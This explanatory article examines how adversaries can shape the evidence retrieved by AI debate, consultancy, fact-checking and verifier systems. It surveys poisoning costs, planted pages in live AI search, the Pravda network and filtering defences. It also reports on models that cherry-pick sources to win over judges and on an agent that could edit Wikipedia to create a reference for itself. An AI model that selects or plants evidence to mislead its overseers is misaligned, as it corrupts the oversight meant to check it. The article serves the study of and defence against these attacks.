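# Debate, fact-checking and verifier models when an adversary shapes the evidence they retrieve

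## Oversight protocols and the documents they rely on

Scalable oversight is the attempt to let a weaker human or model supervise a stronger AI system. Dario Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 with a focus on the shortage of human attention during training. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues focused instead on ability, describing systems that may "outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) give both definitions in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, and add that they know of no documented case of a frontier lab using such a protocol in production. But the need for oversight that scales already exists. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume to overwhelm human reviewers long before the work exceeds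 expert understanding.

A scalable oversight protocol is a set of rules for who argues, what they may show, and who judges. The judge is either a person or a weaker model. On questions of fact, the participants mostly look things up, and the documents they search make up the evidence pool. An outsider who can add documents to the pool, hide some of them, or change the order in which search returns them may be able to change the verdict without tampering with the judge or the models. Adversarial curation is shaping the pool, or what search returns from it, to change a verdict.

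### Why a judge may be unable to check an answer

In an invented example, a judge must decide whether a medicine causes fainting, and the correct answer is yes. The evidence pool holds thousands of documents on many subjects, but only 20 bear on the question. Fourteen report the effect, and the other six are honest studies that found no case because they were too small or too short. The judge would need no protocol if they could read and weigh all 20, but they have time for about five and no training in clinical statistics.

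*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) treats this kind of difficulty as the hardest of three cases. In the first, a human can demonstrate the task. In the second, a human cannot perform the task but can recognise when it is done well, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. In the third, a human cannot even assess the answer, because its flaw is too subtle to spot. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its objection may also be wrong and just as hard to judge.

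Asking the model to explain itself does not solve this problem. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) notes that an explanation need not describe how a model reached its answer, and that explanations optimised to be plausible may mislead. Ordinary training can make the problem worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs they rate highly. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) argues that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful.

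### Judged debate

Irving and colleagues proposed using a second, equally capable AI system to find faults in the first one's answers. Two AI debaters receive the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so training pushes each debater to maximise its own chance of winning. After training, one can use a debater's opening answer without running the debate.

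"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates debate with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments and never has to list everything that matters about Alaska and Bali. The paper compares this to Go, where a novice cannot tell a good move from a bad one but can count the score when two strong players have finished.

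"AI Safety via Debate" rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, the best strategy for both debaters should be honesty, and an analogy with complexity theory suggests that a limited judge could then supervise far stronger systems. The paper treats the claim as an empirical question to be settled setting by setting, and it lists many worries. One is that people may side with whatever they already believe. Another is that many judgments require adding up separate lines of evidence, while a debate explores only one. This is a problem for the medicine example, where fourteen studies must be weighed against six. As a possible fix, the paper suggests that one debater summarise the evidence and the other attack any part of the summary, but it acknowledges that this may not work in general.

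(The word "debate" has a second use. In collaborative debate several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and combine them. No debater has to defend an assigned side, and there need be no separate judge.)

### Why debaters need evidence

Argument alone cannot settle some disputes, such as whether a hidden coin landed heads. The judge needs to see evidence, but the relevant material may be too large to examine in full, as with a huge image or the whole internet. In these cases, Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small pieces of it, on one condition: "Debate only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie."

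In the one experiment in "AI Safety via Debate", the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, committed to different digits, and took turns revealing pixels. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the dishonest debater could choose misleading ones. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen in debate. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The lies that succeeded clustered on the digits 8 and 9, probably, the paper says, because debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest debater could not show that part of an 8 was missing. The limit on which pixels could be revealed therefore seems to have determined which lies worked, even though all the evidence was truthful.

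Debates in ordinary language need evidence that can take the place of pixels. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman described debaters that learn from the judge's confidence. If the judge ends up 75% sure of answer A, the debater for A gets a small reward and the debater for B a small penalty. The reward doesn't directly depend on which answer is true. He says debaters are kept from making things up because they must back factual claims with evidence, such as a link to a scientific paper or code that the judge can run. The judge may also stay at 50-50 if neither side has made a complete case, even when one argued much better.

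A member of the audience asked what happens when both AIs are confidently wrong. Bowman answered that the human has to "actually verify evidence is coming from the sources it's coming from" and check the logic. These checks guard against invented sources, but they help less when a real source is false, or is sound but untypical.

Most experiments have used software to check quotations against the source. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge had not read the science-fiction story being debated. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the system verified as verbatim, so one round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer and could continue for a small score penalty. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs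 judging strong LLMs*, likewise gave judges and debaters a tool that confirms whether a passage appears in the article. In both studies the source was one fixed text that no adversary had tampered with. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most findings on debate come from settings like these, where the judge has no access to the reference material. The check only confirms that a passage appears in the source, so a verbatim quotation from one of the six small studies of the medicine would also pass.

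### Consultancy

Researchers usually compare debate with a baseline called consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues to a judge, who asks questions and then decides. Michael and colleagues, who introduced consultancy, assigned the adviser the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. They allowed the adviser twice as much text and quotation as a single debater, so that the judge saw as much per round as in a debate. The design imitates a worst case of RLHF, in which the rater faces a single persuasive expert who may be lying.

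Consultancy is a rather easy baseline to beat because the adviser must argue for the wrong answer half the time, as Kenton and colleagues concede. They therefore also tested open consultancy, in which the adviser picks its own side, and open debate, in which one debater picks a side and the other must oppose it. Judges caught wrong choices more often in open debate than in open consultancy. Open consultancy is also closer to everyday use. Zhang and colleagues observe that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a situation structured like a consultancy.

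A single adviser chooses every document the judge sees. Suppose six small studies support "no" and fourteen others support "yes". An adviser assigned "no" can quote the six accurately and omit the fourteen. In a debate, the opponent can present the fourteen, but only if its own search finds them.

### How retrieval chooses what anyone reads

Retrieval picks a few documents out of the pool. The system starts with a query, which may be the claim itself or a search phrase, and scores every document in the pool by how closely it matches the query. It then passes the top *k*, often about five, to the downstream models, which usually receive no other documents.

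Search systems commonly rank texts using two kinds of score. A lexical score, such as BM25, is higher when the query and text share words. A semantic score uses a model that turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is close to 1 when their directions nearly match. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, combine the two scores as R = αS + (1 − α)B, where S is the semantic score and B the lexical score, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and α is a weight. On 166 scientific claims, the best weight was α = 0.9. With that weight, the top-ranked sentence was one that annotators had marked as evidence in 56% of cases, and the top five included such a sentence in 94%, which is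 a good reason to return several results. Their system searched within a single known source for each claim, and finding the right documents among thousands is presumably harder.

The formula doesn't account for whether a text is true, who wrote it, or whether it is typical of what others have found. Suppose that in the medicine example, search returns five of the 20 relevant documents in an order unrelated to their findings. Even without an adversary, the small null studies would make up a majority of the five in about 13% of searches. An adversary who can influence the ranking only needs to make that outcome more frequent.

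### Fact-checkers and verifier models

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard fact-checking pipeline, which has no debaters. The system picks out a claim worth checking, retrieves evidence, predicts a verdict from that evidence, and sometimes writes a justification. Documents enter at the retrieval stage, so both the verdict and any justification depend on what was retrieved.

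Newer systems turn the pipeline into a loop. *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trains a fact-checker that decides at each step whether to search, visit a page or stop, with a budget of 30 tool calls. It ends with one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough information. "Conflicting evidence" means that credible, relevant sources disagree and there is no sufficient basis for choosing between them. "Not enough information" does not suggest that the claim is false. Each query changes what the system can consider next. A search for case reports of fainting will bring up different documents from a search for trials of the medicine's safety, and a system that stops early may never run the other search. When the fact-checker visits a page, a separate model reads it and returns a summary.

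A verifier model decides whether a claim is correct, often by comparing it with documents it did not retrieve itself. Its instructions tend to be strict. The prompt for GPT-6 Astra in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) includes the instructions "Judge only from the supplied evidence. Do not use outside knowledge." This stops the model from filling gaps from memory, but it also means the model tests whether the documents support a claim rather than whether the claim is true. A verifier is therefore following its instructions if it answers "supported" when a false document plainly backs the claim.

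The simplest verifier that Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues tested is a natural language inference (NLI) model, which reads five evidence sentences one at a time and estimates the probability that each supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The system multiplies each sentence's support probability by its retrieval score and adds up the results, then does the same for contradiction. If support makes up at least 52% of the combined total, the verdict is "support"; the same threshold applies to contradiction, and anything else counts as "not enough evidence".

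Suppose one retrieved sentence has a retrieval score of 1, a support probability of 0.90 and a contradiction probability of 0.02, while four barely relevant sentences each have a retrieval score of 0.5 and support and contradiction probabilities of 0.03. Weighted by retrieval score, support totals 0.96 and contradiction 0.08, so support gets 92% of the combined total. The authors left out the "neither" probabilities so that one directly relevant sentence could decide the verdict without being diluted by the four barely relevant ones. This is sensible when the evidence is clean, but it also means that a single false or misleading document planted by an adversary could decide the verdict if it ranks high enough.

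This NLI model did poorly on the full benchmark, with a macro-F1 (a measure of accuracy averaged over the three verdicts) of 0.32. The best of the larger language models, which read all five sentences together, reached 0.79. The way those models weigh evidence can't be written as a sum, but they worked from the same five sentences.

### The early warning in WebGPT

Researchers have worried that a model might choose its evidence to please its judge for about as long as models have cited the web. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web, following links and quoting passages, which the system stored as references. Human labelers compared pairs of answers and their references, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences. The best version of WebGPT produced 64 answers and kept the one that the reward model ranked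 highest.

It made sense to require references from WebGPT, because labelers find it much easier to judge how well sources support a claim than whether the claim is true, and they agree with each other more often. But training on these judgments rewards the choice of references as well as the answer. The WebGPT paper warns that this gives models a reason to "cherry-pick" whichever sources seem likely to persuade the labelers, even where those sources misrepresent the evidence as a whole. It describes early signs of this in WebGPT's habit of accepting the assumptions built into a question, and predicts that more capable models will make the problem worse. The habit is suggestive at most, since a model could accept a loaded question without any strategy about sources, but the argument from incentives does not depend on it. OpenAI's announcement of the system concluded that citing sources "will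 not be enough to evaluate factual accuracy".

A few months later, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) had raters mark separately whether an answer was plausible and whether its quotation supported it. This catches a quotation that doesn't support the answer, but it would not catch an accurate quotation from one of the six null studies.

Nakano and colleagues hoped to reduce cherry-picking through debate, by training models to find evidence both for and against a claim. This assumes that the contrary evidence exists and that the opponent can find it. They also described a way this assumption could fail: a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and reinforcement learning would probably reward the model if it happened to do this. They rated the risk from WebGPT as very low because it could only send search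 queries and follow existing links, but those limits don't apply to an agent that can write to the web.

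## Working out who can change the evidence, and how

Anyone designing or assessing a protocol that retrieves documents should first write down what an adversary could do to those documents. Security researchers call this a threat model, and a useful one states what the adversary can't do as well as what they can. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) assume an adversary with little money or skill who can change what a small number of web addresses return. This adversary knows which addresses a dataset lists, but can't add to the list or alter the captions stored with it. The paper also assumes that the people who maintain the dataset are honest. A reader can check each of these assumptions against a real dataset, unlike a vague statement such as "the evidence may be poisoned".

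### Actors and operations

Four operations can change the evidence that reaches a judge: adding documents, withholding them, changing their rank in the search results, and choosing which excerpts anyone reads. Editing a page amounts to withholding the old version and adding a new one. Liu and colleagues' survey of attacks on fact-checkers instead sorts attacks by the part of the pipeline they target and how much text they alter. Knowing the operation is more useful to a protocol designer, because it shows what access the adversary needs.

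A debater mostly chooses excerpts. It also chooses its own search queries and can withhold what it finds, but it can't stop its opponent from finding the same documents. If its tools let it post to the web, it can also add documents, a possibility Nakano and colleagues raised for WebGPT's successors.

An outside publisher can add documents and influence their rank by choosing where to post them. Publishers can also withhold their own material, often for reasons unrelated to any debate. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that websites that block Google's AI crawler are significantly less likely to appear as citations in generative search than in ordinary search results. In the medicine example, if the journals that published the fourteen positive studies blocked crawlers and those that published the six null studies did not, the pool would favour the wrong answer even though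 nobody had tried to mislead.

Whoever runs the index can perform all four operations. For a private collection, this is usually the system's developer, who can inspect the documents and remove bad ones. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with agents that search the open web, where an outside company's proprietary ranking determines what the agent sees.

That ranking may not be neutral. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to ten AI search platforms and collected 17,211 citations. Baidu's platform, Wenxin, drew 24.4% of its citations from sites that Baidu owns, 13.7 times the share those sites received on the other platforms. The figures for ByteDance's Doubao were 25.9% and 13.5 times. This may not be deliberate, since a company might simply index its own sites more thoroughly. But anyone whose threat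 model treats the index as neutral should justify that assumption.

### Who searches what

A planted document can do more damage in a shared pool, because it may reach both debaters and any judge who searches. If the debaters have separate pools, the adversary has to get into each pool to reach both of them. Giving the debaters different search services partly separates their pools. Liu, Hong and colleagues compared the 20 sites that each of ten platforms cited most, using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of sites on both lists by the number on either. The average was 0.201, or about seven shared sites. However, all ten platforms cited the Chinese shopping site SMZDM at least once, so a single post there could in principle reach any of them.

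A judge who searches the same pool as the debaters may find genuine documents that both left out. This helps against selective evidence, but much less against a planted document that ranks well, because the judge's search is likely to return it too.

The adversary's reach is best stated as the number of documents they can corrupt per question, because some defences guarantee a stable answer only while the number of corrupted passages stays below a limit. A percentage of the whole pool doesn't show whether an attack would exceed that limit.

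The table below gives sample entries for a debate about the medicine, where the evidence comes from public web search. The last column is for the reader's own system.

| Question | Sample entry | Your system |
|---|---|---|
| Who can add documents? | Anyone with an account on a site that the search service indexes; a debater, if it can post to the web | |
| Who can withhold documents? | The search company; publishers, for their own pages; each debater, for what only it has found | |
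| Who can change their rank? | The search company directly; publishers indirectly, by choosing where to post | |
| Who chooses the excerpts? | The debaters, and any model that summarises pages for them | |
| Is the pool shared? | Yes, both debaters use the same search service | |
| Does the judge search it too? | Yes, but the judge has time to read only about five documents | |
| How many documents can the adversary affect for one question? | Assume at least five, on sites that the service often cites | |
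| Does the adversary know the question in advance? | They know the topic but not the exact wording | |
| How long does a planted document last? | Assume longer than the debate | |

### Contamination rate and retrieved share

The contamination rate is the share of the whole pool that is planted, and the retrieved share is the share of the returned passages that is planted. The two can differ greatly. Suppose an adversary has planted five passages in a pool of 10,000, a contamination rate of 0.05%. Only 15 genuine passages are relevant to the question, and the search returns ten results. If the planted passages match the query exactly as well as the genuine ones, 20 passages compete equally for ten places and the planted ones fill 2.5 of them on average, a retrieved share of 25%. If the adversary gets all five ranked first, the retrieved share is 50%. These shares are 500 and 1,000 times the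 contamination rate.

More generally, if *m* planted and *g* genuine passages compete equally for *k* places, and *m* + *g* is at least *k*, the planted passages fill *k* × *m* / (*m* + *g*) places on average. This doesn't depend on the size of the pool, so adding a million irrelevant passages would reduce the contamination rate almost to nothing but leave the retrieved share at 25%. Adding 30 genuine passages on the question would reduce the planted passages to one place in ten on average. With only five genuine passages, the planted ones would take half the places without any advantage in ranking.

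Real rankers rarely treat planted and genuine text equally, and they can favour either. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, started with ten web pages for each of 1,000 queries and added up to 20 AI-written pages per query, until these made up 67% of the pages. When the added pages imitated search-optimised articles, they filled about 80% of the top ten places, whether BM25 or a language model did the ranking. When they contained deliberate factual errors, they filled 19% under BM25 and less than 0.1% under the language model.

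The search-optimised pages in that experiment were correct more often than the originals (67% against 52%), and the accuracy of the final answers barely changed. So a high retrieved share shows that planted text is reaching the system, but not how much harm it does. The near-zero result for misleading pages is encouraging, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated generic optimisation and not expert manipulation, so a determined adversary might do better.

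Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, report both measures for misleading sentences that a language model wrote to fit each claim. They added five such sentences for every training claim in two fact-checking datasets:

| Dataset | Contamination rate | Retrieved share |
|---|---|---|
| RAWFC | 3.1% | 6.8–17.4% |
| LIAR-RAW | 7.4% | 16.7–35.2% |

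The ranges cover two search models and three settings for the number of results, with one run of each. Returning more results did not reliably dilute the planted sentences, and their share rose in three of the four combinations of dataset and search model as the number of results went from three to ten. The adversary targeted every training claim, so these contamination rates exaggerate what a narrower attack would need. An adversary targeting a single claim could presumably get a similar retrieved share for it with five sentences.

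### What it costs to insert content

The best-known cost estimate, from Carlini and colleagues, concerns training data. LAION-400M and COYO-700M are lists of hundreds of millions of image addresses with captions, which people download to train models. Some of the addresses are on domains whose registration has lapsed, so anyone can buy the domain and change what the address returns. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in either collection, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. They looked for signs that someone had already done this in LAION-400M and one smaller collection, and found none.

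They made a separate estimate for Wikipedia, which publishes periodic snapshots that many training sets copy. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but an edit made just before a snapshot can remain in it permanently. By their estimate, an adversary could have altered 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot, although blocks and limits on editing would probably keep the real figure lower. They put no price on this attack. (Qazi and colleagues apply the $60 figure to Wikipedia as well, but it covers only the purchase of domains.)

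Neither estimate gives the cost of changing a verdict. The Wikipedia result does apply to protocols that copy their evidence pool from a snapshot, because the pool would still contain the bad edits after volunteers had corrected the live page.

### Deliberate tests on live AI search

Liu, Hong and colleagues tested what an ordinary publisher could do to ten live AI search platforms. They opened normal accounts on sites that the platforms often cited and posted articles about a concept they had invented. Within seven days, eight of the platforms had cited the articles. After a platform first cited them, 63% of its answers about the concept cited at least one of the articles, and 32% repeated distinctive details from them.

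The effect was much weaker for an opinion topic that other people had already written about. Only three platforms cited the new articles, and the two figures fell to 19% and 3.5%. The existing coverage may not explain the whole gap, because the topics differed in other ways, but the result fits the arithmetic above, in which genuine documents take some of the same places.

The choice of site seems to have mattered more than the number of posts. In all five matched comparisons, a single article on a frequently cited site showed up in AI search before its counterpart on a rarely cited one. On the best of the rarely cited sites, it took 20 posts to have any visible effect, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site had none within a week. A threat model that specifies how many documents an adversary can add therefore also needs to specify where the adversary can put them.

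The BBC reporter Thomas Germain, however, changed chatbots' answers with only one page on his own website. In an article reprinted by the Namibian Sun, he describes ranking himself first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app, its AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, though they sometimes noted that it might be a joke. Claude didn't repeat it. Germain told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that his site doesn't get much traffic. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* pointed out that almost nobody searches for the topic, which makes it easy to dominate. It isn't clear why his page succeeded where 40 WordPress posts failed. His site may already have had some standing with search engines, and he asked a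 different set of chatbots different questions.

Companies also sell this kind of placement. Liu, Hong and colleagues paid one vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic, and within 28 minutes it had published 13 posts on five sites. An hour after that, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated details that its answers had not included before the purchase. A single purchase shows that the service can work, but not how often. The vendor was trying to get visibility for a paying client and had no evident reason to think the material was false.

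Deleting a planted document may not end its influence immediately. The researchers deleted the articles used in their main experiment after eleven days, and Doubao was still citing them when the observations ended four days later.

The intent in all these tests is certain because the people responsible described what they did. In one case outside research, the intent is almost as certain. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that is devoted to feeding false information to AI systems. According to AdNews, such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to falsely state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* also reported the error.

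### The dispute over the Pravda network

The most disputed case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard says the network aims to influence chatbots' answers rather than sway readers directly (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025).

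In a later audit, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about an insult that Moldova's parliamentary speaker had supposedly directed at his own people. Euronews (2025) reported that six of them repeated the story as fact, several with links to Pravda sites. The story came from a news report fabricated with AI-generated audio, so someone intended to deceive, but chatbots may not have been the target. The audit also shows the limits of blocking individual sites. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's Copilot had stopped quoting Pravda pages directly by then, but cited the network's posts on the Russian social platform VK instead.

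In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims, repeating each from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while warning that the claim was disputed or unverified. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, and for counting answers as repeating a claim even when they had flagged it as disinformation.

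The paper's main argument is based on the prompts that led to Pravda citations. Nearly all of the 34 citations came in response to claims so obscure that mainstream outlets had not covered them. The paper attributes these citations to data voids, which are topics with few or no reliable sources. If the network had succeeded in influencing chatbots generally, its sites should have turned up in answers to all kinds of prompts.

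One objection is that a data void is also the easiest place for an adversary to succeed, because planted documents have little to compete with. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but they doubt that this one does, because the Pravda sites mass-translate pro-Kremlin material whether or not other outlets cover the subject. Their reading seems fair, though 13 prompts are a small basis for it. Whether the campaign targets gaps affects how often an ordinary question will run into the problem. It matters less for a threat model, because either way a publisher can add documents, and some questions have almost no genuine evidence to set against them.

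### Poor sources without a known attack on AI

Other audits show that bad sources reach users, but not that anyone was targeting AI systems. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 leading chatbots repeated false news claims more than 28% of the time, but it covers false claims of any origin. Web access may be part of the cause. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that web access and fewer refusals had made chatbots more useful on some prompts but had also amplified misinformation.

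Scam shops may have reached chatbots simply by being on the web. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, describes a test by the firm Podqi in which risky shopping sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Many of these sites exist to deceive shoppers. Liu, Hong and colleagues warn that you can't tell from a page alone whether someone paid to place it or what they intended.

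Search can also change an agent's answers when there is no sign of an adversary. Dong and colleagues examined ordinary search results before running their SafeSearch tests, which insert an unreliable page into real results. Of 8,933 top-ranked results, 4.3% came from content farms or similarly unreliable sites. When they asked an agent 1,000 health questions with and without search, its yes-or-no answer changed in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment. If an experiment compared an agent under attack with the same agent without search, changes like these would be wrongly attributed to the adversary, so the comparison should be with the agent using unaltered search results.

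## Relying on one fact-checker or verifier model

In the simplest protocol, a single system retrieves documents and decides whether a claim is true. This takes little compute, and most automated fact-checkers work this way. But no second participant looks for evidence the search missed, so the system has only its own judgment and memory to counter a planted document.

Later work often starts from PoisonedRAG, a study by Zou and colleagues. According to Qazi and colleagues' summary, planting five passages per question gave the attack a 90–99% success rate when GPT-4 was answering questions. They argue that a fact-checker is harder to attack, because a planted passage must rank well and also push the verifier towards a particular wrong verdict.

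### False evidence at the moment of decision

Recent verifiers still believe false claims more strongly when all their evidence is false. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, tested seven models, including GPT-5, on false claims adapted from real news articles. Each model rated its belief in a claim from 1 to 5, with and without fabricated supporting evidence. The evidence raised belief by 93% on average. GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 to 3.91 for the subtlest claims and from 1.19 to 2.86, still just on the disbelieving side, for the most blatant ones.

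This is a worst case, because the models saw no genuine document that could contradict the fabricated ones. It resembles a data void, or a search in which planted documents fill all the results. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, built a benchmark for cases where only part of the evidence is planted. It keeps the claim and the correct verdict fixed while raising the planted share of the evidence, so any change in accuracy must come from the evidence. They found that several verification methods had weaknesses that tests on clean evidence would not have revealed.

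A model can be misled even when it can retrieve the right document. *EchoSpec* (2026) tested four open models on 1,114 questions that required combining several facts. The models could retrieve the original source in every condition, but they followed repeated false text instead and stopped searching. Accurate text can also mislead. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added accurate documents that answered a slightly different question, and the accuracy of search agents fell by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3. In the medicine example, an accurate page about a lower dose might mislead a careless verifier in the same way.

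A verifier's memory may offer some protection. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) reports that verifiers often keep their verdict after the supporting evidence is removed. The paper treats this as a fault and proposes training to correct it, which makes sense if the evidence is sound. But if an adversary controls the evidence, a verifier that follows it more strictly is presumably easier to mislead on topics it already knows. Memory can't help much on new or obscure topics.

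In tests described in *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), gpt-5-mini mostly declined to answer when its evidence contained planted text, while several open-weight models often repeated the planted answer. Declining to answer is usually the safer failure in an oversight protocol, but an adversary could still use it to prevent a true claim from being confirmed.

### Search agents that meet one unreliable page

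The SafeSearch tests by Dong and colleagues are closer to everyday use because they mix one unreliable page with genuine search results. The researchers found that 4.3% of search results were unreliable. If results were independent, about one in five searches returning five results would include at least one unreliable page.

The testers wrote 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: misinformation, bias, advertising, harmful output and prompt injection (instructions in a page meant to take control of the model). Each case pairs an ordinary user's question with a page that could lead to a specific bad outcome. The testers added this page after the five genuine results, and only in the agent's first search, so an agent that searched again had a chance to correct itself. A judging model then checked whether the final answer showed the bad outcome. Human reviewers agreed with its judgments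 more than 95% of the time.

Dong and colleagues ran 17 models in up to three arrangements. GPT-4.1-mini did worst, producing the bad outcome in 90.5% of trials when it received a single set of results for the user's exact words. It failed in 77.8% of trials when it could choose its own searches and 57.4% in a "deep research" arrangement that breaks a question into parts and reviews what it has found. The safest combination was Claude Sonnet 4.5 choosing its own searches, which failed in 4.6% of trials. Misinformation caused the most failures, with an average failure rate of 72.9% in the single-search arrangement, compared with 55.3% for prompt injection.

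These rates are useful for comparing agents, but they don't reliably predict how often a deployed system fails. Dong and colleagues kept a test case only if a small model, Qwen3-8B, failed with the unreliable page and passed without it, which removed cases where the page was too easy to resist. They also tested models from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Raising the search limit helped only when the agent was forced to use all its searches. GPT-4.1-mini failed about 74% of the time whether it was allowed three, six or nine searches, because it tended to stop early. When the testers made it use the full allowance, it failed 49.9% of the time with three searches and 36.7% with nine. The planted page appeared only once in these tests, so extra searching might help less against a page that ranks well for many queries and keeps coming back.

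A warning in the prompt about unreliable websites did little. Filtering the results first with GPT-4.1-mini roughly halved the failures, but it caught only 44.2% of the unreliable pages, even though they were not specially designed to look trustworthy. The same model could therefore recognise some unreliable pages when that was its only task, yet still relied on such pages when answering a question.

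### A verifier that learned from contaminated evidence

Qazi and colleagues studied a different kind of damage by contaminating the evidence used to train a verifier. Their results are easy to misread, partly because the team reports them as changes in F1.

F1 combines precision and recall, two measures of how well a verifier uses a given verdict. Suppose 50 claims are true, and a verifier labels 40 claims "true", 30 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its "true" labels that are right, is 30/40, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of true claims that it found, is 30/50, or 0.60. With precision P and recall R, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which here is 0.67. When there are several possible verdicts, researchers usually calculate F1 for each and average the results.

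With 3.1% of the RAWFC pool and 7.4% of the LIAR-RAW pool planted, F1 fell by up to 46.9% in relative terms. The largest loss was in the LIAR-RAW run with the highest retrieved share, 35.2%, where F1 fell about 13 points, from 0.280 to 0.148. The starting score was already low, since random guessing among LIAR-RAW's six possible verdicts would score about 0.17 if they were equally common. On RAWFC, which has three verdicts, the largest relative loss was 15.2%.

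Averages over five runs support the finding for LIAR-RAW, where F1 fell by about half. On RAWFC, it fell by about 7%, which is similar to the variation between runs. Qazi and colleagues suggest that F1 fell more on LIAR-RAW because a verifier choosing among six verdicts is easily pushed to a wrong one. They may be right, but LIAR-RAW also had more than twice RAWFC's contamination rate, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of verdicts.

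The planted sentences were only in the training evidence, and Qazi and colleagues tested the verifier on evidence from the clean pool. The verifier's performance probably fell because it had seen many true claims alongside text denying them, and false claims alongside text confirming them, and so learned to give evidence the wrong weight. The study therefore measures how badly a verifier performs after learning from bad evidence, not how often a planted document fools a sound verifier during a live check.

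An outside publisher who plants a page this week could affect a live search, but to reproduce the damage in this study, they would need to get text into a collection before a developer used it for training. A developer who buys or downloads a ready-made verifier may be unable to tell whether that happened.

### What filtering recovered

Qazi and colleagues also propose a filter, called GLAD, which tries to remove planted sentences after retrieval. It retrieves 20 sentences for a claim, gives each a suspicion score and passes the 10 least suspicious to the verifier. The score has two equally weighted parts:

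- The first measures how close a sentence's meaning is to that of the other 19, using the vectors from the search model. A sentence that resembles the claim but not the other evidence looks suspicious.
- The second compares the words. It sorts the 20 sentences into three groups by vocabulary, treats the largest group as genuine, and penalises sentences that are far from it or belong to a small group.

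GLAD removed 70–86% of the planted sentences. The table shows average F1 over five runs, using two search models. The last column is the share of the lost F1 that the filter restored.

| Dataset and search model | Clean | Contaminated | With GLAD | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC, Nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.570 | All |
| RAWFC, Qwen | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.563 | 72% |
| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.236 | 73% |
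| LIAR-RAW, Qwen | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.239 | 80% |

The filter changed F1 by at most 0.012 on clean evidence, so an operator could leave it on without knowing whether an attack was under way. An older filter, RAGDefender, did much worse, catching only 27–38% of these sentences. Its developers had reported 94% detection against less fluent planted text.

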